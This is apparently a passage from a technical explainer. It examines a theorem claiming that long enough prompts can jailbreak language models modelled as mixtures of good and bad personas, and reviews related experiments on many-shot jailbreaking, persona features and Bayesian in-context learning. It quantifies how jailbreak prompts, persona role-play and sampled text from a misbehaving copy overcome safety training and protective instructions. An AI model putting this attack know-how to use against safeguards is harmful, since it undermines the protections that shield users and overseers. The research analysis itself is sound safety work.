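Each sentence of the prompt multiplies the weight of P₋ relative to P₊ by the same factor. After three sentences, P₋ still has only a third of one per cent of the weight, so a developer who tested only prompts of up to that length would see a well-behaved model. After five sentences, it has nearly 99%. The two components have equal weight when the prompt has log(1/α)/β sentences, or 4.1 in this example.

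Reducing α helps little. If better training made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer, the adversary would need another 6.9 nats of evidence, or about 1.4 more sentences at β = 5 and about a third of a sentence at β = 20. To double the guaranteed length from 5.3 to 10.7 sentences at β = 5, the developer would have to reduce α from 10⁻⁹ to about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹.

These lengths are upper limits, so shorter prompts may also work. The formal theorem guarantees only an average score close to γ or lower. Some summaries overstate this, including an informal statement in the April 2023 version that some prompt produces the bad behaviour with probability 1. If sentences score either +1 or −1 and γ is −0.2, roughly 60% of replies are harmful. The theorem guarantees near-certain harm only if P₋ itself is almost always harmful.

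The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, although dangerous instructions would usually take many. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the same proof could use paragraphs as its units, with different values of α and β. The adversary's six-sentence prompt would then become six paragraphs long.

### When training makes the component rarer but easier to recognise

The prompt length depends on both α and β, and safety training could change both. Suppose a model starts with α = 10⁻³ and β = 2. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 6.4 sentences. Training then makes the ill-behaved component a million times rarer but easier to distinguish, so that α = 10⁻⁹ and β = 5. The bound falls to 5.3 sentences. Ordinary users would see far less harm, but the theorem would guarantee a slightly shorter prompt.

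The numbers in this example are invented, but Wolf and colleagues take the possibility seriously. The first version of their paper listed it among the main findings, under the heading that training on human feedback "can make things worse". The conference version presents it as an open conjecture, with some preliminary measurements in its favour. Wolf and colleagues prove that a larger β shortens the guaranteed prompt, but they do not prove that training raises β.

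A developer might instead try to lower β by making P₊ more likely to write the kinds of sentences that P₋ writes, so that such sentences reveal less about which component produced them. For example, an insult is weaker evidence that a writer is abusive if well-behaved writers often quote insults to criticise them.

The proof can also hold if the evidence per sentence shrinks as the prompt gets longer. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues replace β with β/n^η, where n is the length of the text so far and η (eta) is at least zero but below one. The total evidence from n sentences is then at least βn^(1−η), which still grows without limit. With η = ½, the worked example at β = 5 needs 29 sentences instead of 6. If the evidence shrank so fast that its total stayed finite, the odds would level off, as in the earlier example of shrinking multipliers, and a small enough α would protect the model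 from this method.

### Protective instructions

Developers often begin the model's input with instructions to behave well. In the mixture these instructions are evidence for P₊, so they push the odds of P₋ down further before the adversary has written anything. Theorem 2 gives the length of a prompt that overcomes them. If the protective text has m sentences, the adversary needs the length from Theorem 1 plus

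(β′/β)m + (σ/β)√(m/δ) + 1

more sentences. Here β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence that a sentence from P₊ gives against P₋. The evidence varies from text to text, and σ² (sigma squared) limits its variance per sentence. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ (delta), because an unusually strong set of instructions could give more evidence than average.

This result needs stronger assumptions than Theorem 1. The two components must remain distinguishable after any text that ends with a harmful sentence, and P₋ must always assign a higher probability than P₊ to a given harmful sentence. The extra 1 in the formula counts a harmful sentence that the adversary adds after the instructions to make the components diverge again.

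Suppose the developer adds ten protective sentences to the worked example at β = 5, with β′/β = 2, σ/β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. The bound rises from 6 sentences to 32. With twenty protective sentences, it rises to 54. By this measure, adding protective sentences is far more effective than reducing α. To match the increase from ten protective sentences, the developer would have to divide α by more than 10⁵⁶.

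The comparison overstates how much the instructions protect, however, because both figures are upper limits on what the adversary needs. If Nardo is right that good conduct is weak evidence, a protective sentence gives much less evidence than a harmful one, and β′/β could be well below 1. Wolf and colleagues measured a ratio of 2 to 3, but on text from the ill-behaved side.

An adversary with unlimited space can outweigh the instructions, however long they are. Real systems limit the length of their input, which according to the paper could in theory act as a guardrail. In the example with ten protective sentences, a limit of 20 sentences would rule out the prompt that is guaranteed to work. This would not prove the model safe, since a shorter prompt might still work.

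### Conversations and role-play

In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text it continues. If a user starts with a bare request for a racist remark, a safety-trained model will probably refuse. The refusal is typical of P₊, so it reduces the odds of P₋ for the next turn. Each good reply works like a short protective instruction.

Theorem 3 shows that the adversary can still succeed, but has to outweigh the model's replies as well as the prior. The total length of the adversary's messages grows with the total length of the replies, and each turn also needs one harmful sentence to make the components diverge again. With the same values as before and five replies of three sentences each, the bound is 71 sentences across the conversation, compared with 6 in a single prompt. Within this framework, the adversary does best to present all the evidence in the first message.

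The same process can return a model to good behaviour after a jailbreak. The harmful replies it has already written are evidence for P₋. According to the April 2023 version, bringing the model back takes text comparable in length to the prompt that jailbroke it, so a short reminder to behave would not be enough.

That version also extends the framework from two components to many, which it calls personas. This is closer to the original picture of a model as a blend of characters, but it makes the proof harder. A prompt that favours one persona over another might favour a third even more, so the adversary needs text that raises the chosen persona above all the others. The proof therefore assumes that each new sentence from the chosen persona is expected to add at least β nats of evidence against every rival, whatever text came before.

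The paper concludes that asking a model to imitate a persona with bad habits can be more efficient than asking for the bad behaviour directly. In the length formula, this could happen when the persona's style is more recognisable than the behaviour alone, which makes β larger. This is one explanation for early ChatGPT jailbreaks that asked the model to play a rebellious character.

### Picking the best of several replies

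Another defence is to generate several replies and show the user only the one that scores best. If each reply comes from P₋ with probability w, all N replies come from P₋ with probability w^N. When w is 99%, the chance that 100 replies all come from P₋ is only 37%, so the system would usually have a good reply to choose.

Theorem 4 shows that this defence adds only log N to the evidence the adversary needs:

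n = (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 + log N).

This is because the chance that at least one of N replies comes from P₊ is at most N(1 − w). To keep this chance as small as it is for one reply, the adversary must shrink 1 − w by a factor of N. With 100 replies and β = 5, this takes less than one extra sentence. In the worked example, the six-sentence prompt already gives P₋ a weight of 99.99%, so 100 replies would all come from P₋ about 99% of the time.

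However, the proof assumes that every reply from P₋ is bad, which the theorem's conditions don't require. Suppose γ is −0.2, sentences score either +1 or −1, and 40% of the replies from P₋ are harmless. Then 100 independent replies would almost certainly include a harmless one, and a perfect judge would pick it, however much weight P₋ had. The bound for this defence is therefore convincing only when nearly every reply from P₋ is harmful.

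### From one prompt to most prompts

Theorem 1 guarantees at least one suitable prompt of the given length, which would be little help to an adversary if such prompts were very rare. Wolf and colleagues show in Theorem 5 that most long enough texts sampled from P₋ will work.

This needs the limit σ² on the variance again, because an average of β nats per sentence could come from a few extremely revealing texts and many uninformative ones. With limited variance, the evidence in a long text is unlikely to fall far below its average. A random text from P₋ then brings the model's score below γ + ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that its length is greater than both

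(2/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) and 4σ² / (β²δ).

The first quantity is twice the length in Theorem 1, to allow for texts that carry only half the average evidence. The second makes the text long enough that such a shortfall is rare. With α = 10⁻⁹, ε = 0.01, β = 5, σ/β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the two quantities are 10.7 and 10, so at least 90% of 11-sentence texts from P₋ would work. Raising the success rate to 99% increases the second quantity to 100 sentences.

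An adversary who could sample from P₋ would therefore hardly need to search for a prompt. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, as the paper acknowledges, so its experiments used a substitute, a copy of the model trained to behave badly. Prompts from this copy made the original behave badly too. A substitute can be enough because, by the formula for the odds, a prompt works if its likelihood ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) is much larger than (1 − α)/α, regardless of its source.

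## Do real language models satisfy the theorem's assumptions?

Nobody has shown that a real language model satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Experiments support the weaker claim that models can represent many characters, some of them malicious, and that text in the prompt shifts a model from one towards another. The theorem also assumes that the model has a component that stays bad after every prompt, and that evidence for this component keeps accumulating as the prompt grows.

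### The headline and the premise

Rohin Shah objected on LessWrong to the April 2023 abstract, which did not indicate that the proof assumes anything beyond the behaviour having a nonzero probability. A revised abstract adds that the result holds within the limits of the framework.

Shah's model with three outputs looked like a counterexample to Theorem 1. It can be split into two components. The first has weight 0.8 and always writes "A", while the second has weight 0.2 and writes "C" after the empty prompt and "B" after any other. The components never write the same output, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. The second component also behaves as badly as possible after the empty prompt, and Shah took this to be enough for the theorem to apply.

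A commenter whom Shah calls Lukas pointed out that Shah had misread the definition. It requires the supremum of the component's scores over all prompts, roughly the highest score, to be at most γ. Shah had read it as the infimum, roughly the lowest, which would require bad behaviour after only one prompt. Shah conceded the point but still found the theorem uninformative. Shah thought that if bad behaviour is always possible and the adversary can always supply evidence for it, it is no surprise that enough evidence makes it probable.

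Another participant then argued that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption, because that assumption makes the model in effect infer from the prompt which component is writing. This participant saw some value in the result as a formal version of the reasoning behind the Waluigi effect, but said that assuming models really make this inference is a substantial assumption.

### A bad component with a vanishing weight

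In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture assumption by arguing that anyone can split a model according to the sources of its training text. This is true, but it doesn't show whether the group of bad sources stays bad after every prompt.

Even an always-bad component may have too little weight to matter. Suppose the model that ignores its prompt writes texts of ten sentences, each harmful with a probability of 10%. Let P₋ cover the texts in which all ten sentences are harmful, and P₊ all the others. After any prompt that P₋ could have written, it continues with more harmful sentences. Each harmful sentence is also strong evidence for P₋, at least 2.3 nats, because a harmful sentence is certain under P₋ and has a probability below 0.1 under P₊.

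The theorem's formula doesn't give a usable jailbreak in this example, where the probability of harm stays at 10%. The weight of P₋ is only 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so with ε = 0.01 the formula gives a prompt of 13 sentences, three more than the whole text contains. Longer texts don't help the adversary, because each extra sentence divides the weight by ten and adds one sentence to the required prompt. A positive probability of harm can supply an always-bad component for texts of any fixed length, but its weight may shrink towards zero as the texts get longer, and the theorem is only useful to an adversary if the weight stays large enough for the required prompt to fit within the text.

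Wolf and colleagues also looked for the two components inside small Llama models. For each of about 100 behaviours, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the last token of 500 statements that showed the desired behaviour and 500 that showed the opposite. The classifier separated the two kinds with an average accuracy of about 95%. However, this doesn't show that the models contain two components. One of the behaviours was a belief in gun rights, for example, and a network can distinguish statements for and against gun rights without having a separate component for each.

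The paper tries to turn these internal states into a mixture. It splits each state into a good and a bad part, expands the exponentials in softmax as infinite series, and assigns the terms that come only from the bad part to P₋. If the bad part adds x to a token's score, those terms sum to eˣ − 1. This is negative when x is negative, so the terms don't form a probability distribution if any token has a negative x. Even when they do form one, it covers only the next token after one prompt, while the theorem needs a component that gives probabilities for whole texts.

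In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat trained to behave badly stands in for P₋. The ordinary chat model stands in for P₊ when they estimate β, and for the whole mixture when they demonstrate misalignment. It could stand in for P₊ because it kept behaving well when the bad statements were in plain text, the format used to estimate β. It behaved badly in the other experiment, where the statements had markers for the turns of a conversation. The main estimate of β therefore comes from prompts that did not jailbreak the model. A mixture can fit both results if its bad component writes only in the conversation format, but then bad sentences alone are not enough evidence to make the mixture behave badly.

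### Models that forget, switch or misbehave only sometimes

The participant who singled out the mixture assumption also described models that would violate it, such as one that can disregard part of its prompt. In the earlier example, the ill-behaved component had a prior weight of one in a billion, and each sentence of the prompt added 5 nats of evidence for it. A model that used only the last three sentences would never give that component more than 0.33% of the weight.

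Another is a model in which the character can change partway through a text, as happens in novels and forum threads. Suppose that a bad character writes only harmful sentences, a good one writes only harmless ones, and after each sentence by the bad character there is a 20% chance that the good one takes over. Even if the bad character definitely wrote the prompt's last sentence, the next sentence has only an 80% chance of being harmful. If the chance of switching were 99.9%, the chance of harm would be 0.1%. The theorem applies to neither model because neither has a component that is always bad, but the model with the 20% switching rate can still be jailbroken.

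A bad character may also behave well some of the time, as a con artist does. This violates the condition as Wolf and colleagues state it, but their proof only requires P₋ to behave badly after the prompt that the adversary picks. Suppose that 90% of long texts from P₋ carry enough evidence, as in Theorem 5, and that P₋ continues badly after only 20% of them. At least 10% of the texts have both properties, and any of these will serve as the prompt. The proof still fails for a character that stops misbehaving once the text has given it away.

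Each new sentence can also provide less evidence for the ill-behaved component as the prompt grows. The appendix allows the evidence to shrink as β/n^η, but only for η below one. If the nth sentence gives β/n nats (η = 1), the total still grows without limit, but the worked example needs 117 sentences instead of 6. If it gives β/n² nats (η = 2), the total in that example never exceeds 8.2 nats, and the odds of the ill-behaved component stay below four in a million.

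### A conversation has two authors

The proof depends on the probability that the model gives to the prompt. This probability is meaningful after pretraining, because the model learned to predict every token of its training text. But developers often fine-tune chat models to predict only the Assistant's replies, not the user's messages.

The network still returns a probability for every token in the user's message, so the algebra still holds. But fine-tuning can change how the model replies to a message without making its probability for that message more accurate. For example, a developer can train the model to answer abuse politely, whatever probability it gives to the abuse. The prompt's probability is then of little use for predicting which kind of reply will follow.

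Conversations also fit badly with the picture of a text as having a single author, since a rude user is only weak evidence of a rude Assistant. Suppose that 5% of users in the well-behaved component are abusive throughout and the Assistant is polite to all of them, while every user in the ill-behaved component is abusive throughout. An abusive first sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by 20, or 3 nats. Further abuse doesn't change the odds, because an abusive user stays abusive in both components. A prior weight of one in a billion therefore rises to at most about 20 in a billion, however long the message is.

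Misconduct by the Assistant itself would be better evidence. The theorem lets the adversary write any text, including the Assistant's side of the conversation, but a chat service may let users write only their own side.

### Do models update like Bayesians?

In the mixture, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by exactly its likelihood ratio. Researchers have tested how closely language models follow this rule on simple problems with known answers, such as estimating a coin's bias.

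Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed open models a series of coin flips and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. Before seeing any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Models without instruction training gave heads about 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models actual flips had more effect than stating the bias. As few as three flips significantly improved the forecasts of Llama-3.1-8B, but even after 100 its forecasts did not fully match the coin's bias.

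The researchers then changed the coin's bias from 75% to 25% heads halfway through 100 flips. A Bayesian who believed the bias was fixed would count all flips equally. The models' forecasts were better fitted by a rule that multiplies the weight of everything earlier by a constant factor at each new flip. The best-fitting factor ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.88, so a flip kept about 28% of its weight ten flips later. For the instruction-tuned version it was 0.47, which leaves about 0.05%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models generally discount earlier flips faster. Two of their three pairs fit this, but in the Mistral pair the instruction-tuned model discounts them more slowly.

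Forgetting could make a model harder or easier to prompt into harmful text, depending on whether the prior fades along with the evidence. Suppose we apply the factor of 0.31 to the worked example, where each sentence adds 5 nats of evidence. If only the evidence fades, it never adds up to more than 7.2 nats, far short of the 20.7 needed to offset the prior. But in the rule that fits the coin flips, the prior fades too, and the ill-behaved component then reaches 99% of the weight after two sentences, compared with five in the ordinary mixture. We can't tell from the coin experiments whether a model's trained tendency to refuse fades in this way.

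Larger models still depart from the ideal, often in the opposite direction from smaller ones. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the results of 100 coin flips during a conversation. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, and larger ones frequently overshot towards certainty. A model that overshoots in the same way on evidence about character would need a shorter prompt than the theorem gives.

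In another task, the models read 50 film ratings by one user, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but did not reliably predict the rating better. The theorem doesn't allow for this gap between identification and prediction, because in it the weight that the prompt gives to a component directly sets how often the model writes like that component. A real model might identify a text's author as malicious and still not continue the text as that author would.

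Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayesian updating called the martingale property. Suppose the order of observations carries no information, as with flips of one coin. If a Bayesian imagines further flips and treats them as real, the forecast may change in any one case, but it stays the same on average because imagined flips contain no new information.

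Researchers gave language models 50 coin flips, had them generate more, and compared the results with those of an ideal Bayesian. With 25 further flips, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. With 100, models left it more often. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on invented patient records.

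Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. But they point out that small errors build up over long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100.

Their result does not refute the mixture either. The test assumes that order carries no information, which is true of coin flips but not of sentences in a conversation. The weights in a mixture follow Bayes' rule even when its components depend on order, because the formula for the weights holds by algebra for any distribution over whole texts that is split in two. It would be more useful for experiments to test whether real models have components, such as recognisable characters, that are stable enough for the split to predict anything.

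### Do models contain separate characters?

A network trained on data from a mixture of distributions can learn to work like a mixture internally. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, with each sequence coming from one die in a fixed set. Inside the network, they found a vector for each die. Partway through a sequence, the internal state contained a weighted average of these vectors, and the weights approximated the Bayesian probability of each die given the rolls so far.

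When their training was varied enough, the networks also adapted to dice that were not in the training data, using directions almost at right angles to the learned vectors. A prompt can therefore move a network beyond the components it learned, but the theorem assumes a fixed list of two components. In another task, which hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens, each component no longer corresponded to a single vector.

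Results from full-sized language models are less exact, because nobody can calculate the correct probability of a persona. Yan and colleagues report that in an instruction-tuned model, the weights on persona vectors changed with the evidence in the prompt much as Bayesian probabilities would. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a matching S-shaped rise in a model's apparent belief as examples accumulate.

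Models can also tell some of their own characters apart. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) tested this by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, then asking it, as those personas and as the ordinary Assistant, whether it had written the summaries. In a smaller comparison of ten personas, the less probable a text was under the Assistant relative to the persona that wrote it, the less often the model claimed to have written it (correlation −0.88). Comparing likelihoods would produce this pattern, but the paper did not identify a mechanism inside the network that makes such a comparison.

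Some of the characters are malicious. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) studied why training GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. Ten of these strongly controlled the malicious behaviour, and the most effective one represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original, safety-trained GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the badly trained versions.

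In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits Wolf and colleagues' suggestion that bad components come from the training text.

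These experiments show that safety training can leave a malicious character in the network. But strengthening a feature changes the network's internal state directly, while an adversary who can only write prompts is limited to the states that prompts can produce.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *The Assistant Axis* that prompts can make models adopt harmful characters too. They asked three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the average internal state for each. These states differed mainly along a single direction, with the ordinary Assistant near one end and characters such as ghosts and bards at the other. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona produced harmful replies 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona.

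However, distance from the Assistant does not by itself determine how often a model gives harmful replies. The "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. The theorem's ill-behaved component would therefore have to be a particular group of characters, not everything other than the Assistant.

The effect of earlier text also seems weaker than in the theorem. Lu and colleagues measured each reply's position along the Assistant direction in thousands of simulated exchanges. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on the previous position. Messages in one conversation resemble each other, so earlier messages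 may still have an indirect effect. But if the latest message dominates, one ordinary question could bring a model back to the Assistant, while in Wolf and colleagues' account this takes about as much text as the jailbreak did.

Characters that lie along a continuous direction may also combine differently from the components of a mixture. Suppose a good character gives a harmful reply one time in a billion, and a bad one gives it 90% of the time. A mixture with equal weights gives the harmful reply 45% of the time. If the network instead averages the two characters' scores for the harmful reply and for a harmless one, softmax gives the harmful reply a probability of about one in 10,000. A prompt that moved the model halfway from the good character to the bad one would then leave it nearly harmless, and the theorem's formula would greatly overstate the prompt's effect.

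## What happens to the probability as a prompt supplies more examples?

The probability of a suppressed behaviour generally rises as the prompt supplies more examples of it, slowly at first, then quickly, before levelling off. In most experiments, safety training delayed this rise but didn't stop it. The clearest exception is a small model trained on such prompts. Afterwards, the probability hardly changed as examples were added, though nobody tested the model with more than 48.

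### A chatbot and its badly behaved copy

Wolf and colleagues tested their theorem's main prediction on Llama 2 13B chat, an open chatbot from Meta. As a substitute for the ill-behaved component, they fine-tuned a copy of the chatbot on 450 statements expressing a disagreeable personality. They sampled ten prompts, each at least ten sentences long, from this copy and gave them to the original chatbot one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they drew 32 replies and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each was good or bad.

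After one sentence, all the replies were still good. The share of good replies then fell along an S-shaped curve, as the theorem predicts. When the input began with the chatbot's default protective instructions, the share fell about one sentence later.

The researchers also measured the KL divergence from the copy to the original as the prompt grew. In a mixture, if each sentence of the prompt supplies β nats of evidence, the divergence after n sentences is at most

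log(1 + e^(log(1/α) − βn)).

This limit starts near log(1/α), falls by about β with each sentence, and levels off near zero once n passes log(1/α)/β. The measured curve had a similar shape. A straight line fitted to its first part gave log(1/α)/β ≈ 3, so the two components would have equal weight after about three sentences, and the replies turned bad at a similar prompt length.

For the two behaviours they tested, Wolf and colleagues put log(1/α) at 18 to 30 nats, a prior weight of between about one in 70 million and one in ten trillion. Dividing by the ratio of three gives a β of 6 to 10 nats per sentence. Their higher estimate for β, about 20, comes from a different copy of the model, whose prompts did not make the original misbehave. Combining that estimate with the ratio of three would be a mistake, because 20 nats per sentence over three sentences gives a log(1/α) of 60, twice the top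 of the range.

The experiment shows that a few sentences of typical misconduct can make a safety-trained model misbehave, and that a badly behaved copy can supply those sentences without any search. It doesn't show that the original contains the copy as a component, because the divergence would also shrink in a model that only imitates the style of the text it is continuing. The estimates of α and β therefore describe the difference between two networks, and they equal the theorem's quantities only if the copy matches a real component. The behaviours tested were fairly mild (disagreeableness and opposition to immigration), so the results may not apply to dangerous instructions.

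Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on the pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training. It produced bad replies after a single sentence, and its estimated β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chatbot's. This is the evidence for their conjecture that safety training lowers α but raises β. However, the two tests used different copies, and only the chatbot's prompts contained conversation markers, so the format could account for some of the difference. A chatbot that had simply become more certain of its own wording would also diverge more from almost any other text.

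### A higher starting point or a flatter curve

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested much longer prompts. They gave models up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, followed by a new request. On several tasks, Claude 2.0 never complied after 5 examples but consistently complied after 256. In a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models they tried, including GPT-4, show those traits.

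They also tracked the negative log-probability of the harmful reply, which we can call its surprise. The surprise fell according to a power law:

−log p(n) = C · n^(−r) + L.

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, the exponent r sets how fast the surprise falls, and L is a level it never falls below. If L is zero, the curve on a graph with two logarithmic axes is a straight line with intercept C and slope −r. Anil and colleagues found similar curves for tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia questions, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. Larger models had steeper slopes.

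Training that raises C has a very different effect from training that lowers r. Suppose that C = 16, r = ½ and L = 0. The table gives the probability of the harmful reply in this invented model, after training that doubles C, and after training that halves r instead.

| Examples in the prompt | Before training | C doubled | r halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% | 0.000000000001% | 0.00001% |
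| 16 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 256 | 37% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 1,024 | 61% | 37% | 5.9% |
| 65,536 | 94% | 88% | 37% |

With a single example, training that doubles C looks far better than training that halves r, and with 16 examples the two look the same. But to reach a probability of 37%, an adversary needs four times as many examples if C doubles and 256 times as many if r halves. If r fell to zero, extra examples would have no effect. Raising the floor, L, would also help, because a floor of 5 nats keeps the probability below 0.7% however long the prompt is.

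Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, by imitation or by reinforcement learning, raised C and left r roughly unchanged. They then trained models specifically to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. When they tested the imitation-trained model with up to 30 examples, C had risen again, but r had hardly changed and L showed no significant change. Reinforcement learning on such prompts gave the same pattern. They concluded that more training of this kind would delay the attack but not prevent it, though they left open whether a qualitatively different method might work.

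A higher C still gives some protection because the prompt needs more examples. In the theorem's mixture, doubling log(1/α) only doubles the number of sentences needed to outweigh it. Under a power law with an exponent below one, doubling C more than doubles the number of examples, and the prompt may no longer fit in the model's input. But input limits grew from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023, according to Anil and colleagues. They also report that combining the examples with another type of jailbreak can lower C again.

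### What training does to the prior

The power law describes the curve but doesn't identify what training has changed inside the model. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived an alternative formula by treating the model as a mixture. With two components, it gives the probability of another example of the behaviour after n examples as

p(n) = (α·a^(Kn+1) + (1 − α)·b^(Kn+1)) / (α·a^(Kn) + (1 − α)·b^(Kn)).

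The behaviour's component has prior weight α and gives each example probability a, while the rest of the model gives it a lower probability, b. After n examples, the odds of the component are α/(1 − α) × (a/b)^(Kn), where K is how much each example counts, in full updates, and can be above or below 1. Each example therefore adds K·log(a/b) nats of evidence for the component, which corresponds to β in the theorem, counted per example.

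For instance, with a = 0.9, b = 0.01 and K = 0.1, each example adds 0.45 nats. A component with a prior weight of one in 10,000 matches the weight of the rest of the model after about 20 examples. If training cuts the prior weight to one in 100 million, this takes about 41 examples, but the probability still ends up close to 0.9. Training that lowered K would slow the rise, and training that lowered a would both slow the rise and reduce the final probability.

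Arora and colleagues first tried the formula on small networks trained on symbols from five equally common artificial sources. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be. They then fine-tuned the networks on only one of the sources. Small amounts of this training shifted the prior sharply towards that source but left the networks' knowledge of the other four (the value of a for each) mostly intact, so examples could bring the suppressed sources back. With enough training, that knowledge deteriorated too. The prior moved more slowly in larger networks, which needed more training before examples could no longer bring a suppressed source back.

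Direct preference optimisation, which trains a network on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, affected the networks' knowledge of all five sources, including the favoured one. It also changed the shape of the curves so much that every formula fitted them less well. Fine-tuning can therefore change more than the prior, at least in networks of this size.

Arora and colleagues then compared the pretrained Base and fine-tuned Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on three personality tests and a set of harmful requests from HarmBench. The fitted prior for unsafe behaviour was lower in Instruct, but after enough examples the posterior (the weight of the behaviour given the prompt) approached its maximum in both versions. The researchers read this as evidence that instruction tuning mostly changes the prior. They suggest this may be because developers use far less computation for fine-tuning than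 for pretraining.

The formula guarantees that the posterior approaches one as examples accumulate whenever a is greater than b. The experiment showed that this happened within the length of prompt the model can read, which the formula does not guarantee. The experiment compared only one pair of models.

Other curves fitted the data about as well as the Bayesian formula. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The Bayesian formula did better in one test on the artificial data, where they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. Its error was 0.049,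 compared with 0.062 for the power law. The conclusion that training changed the prior and little else depends on using the Bayesian formula, because the other curves have no prior.

### Do later examples count for less?

The simplest form of the theorem assumes that each sentence adds at least a fixed amount of evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* suggests that later examples add less. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from each of five personas that training had suppressed, such as a psychopathic one. The best-fitting curve was S-shaped, with total evidence growing in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below one. The theorem can allow for this kind of decline in the evidence each example adds.

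The same experiment varied the starting point by adding a vector to the network's internal state, a technique called activation steering. This shifted the curve so that the model needed more or fewer examples before it changed its answers, much as a change of prior would. A formula combining the effects of examples and steering predicted the model's probabilities at held-out steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98. A small amount of steering can therefore suddenly change the model's behaviour when the prompt has already brought it near the steep part of the curve.

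Newer models show a similar rise. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested seven models that accept both images and text. The table shows how often four of them gave a harmful reply in the text-only version of the attack.

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 29.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% |
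| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 37.6% | 40.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 43.5% | 53.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.0% | 52.0% | 63.8% | 71.6% |

The rates are high even without examples because Zhang and colleagues also altered the final request to make it more likely to succeed. They altered the examples in the same way. The table therefore shows how much examples add to another attack, not the success rate of plain examples.

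Zhang and colleagues explain the rise by supposing that the model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that each example adds a fixed amount of evidence for the harmful one. If so, each example should raise the log-odds of a harmful reply by the same amount. For GPT-5.4, the first four examples raised the log-odds by about 1.2 nats, but the next eight added only 0.8 in total. The rise also slowed for Qwen3-VL-8B. This would happen if later examples provided less evidence, but also if the easiest requests got harmful replies after a few examples and only harder ones remained.

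These steps are also much smaller than the 5 to 20 nats per sentence that Wolf and colleagues estimated. GPT-5.4 gained about 2 nats over 12 examples, or 0.17 per example. At that rate, a behaviour that started with odds of one in a billion would need about 125 examples to become as likely as not, compared with four or five sentences at β = 5. It would need more if each example kept adding less evidence than the one before.

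The researchers also fitted a formula with terms for the number of examples, the share that were harmful, the strength of the alterations and the variety of topics. Its predictions of success rates for held-out combinations were off by about 3 percentage points on average. This shows the effect is regular enough to forecast, but it is weak evidence for two modes. Their direct evidence is that two clusters fit Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states better than one, three or four did, but a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies might produce two clusters anyway.

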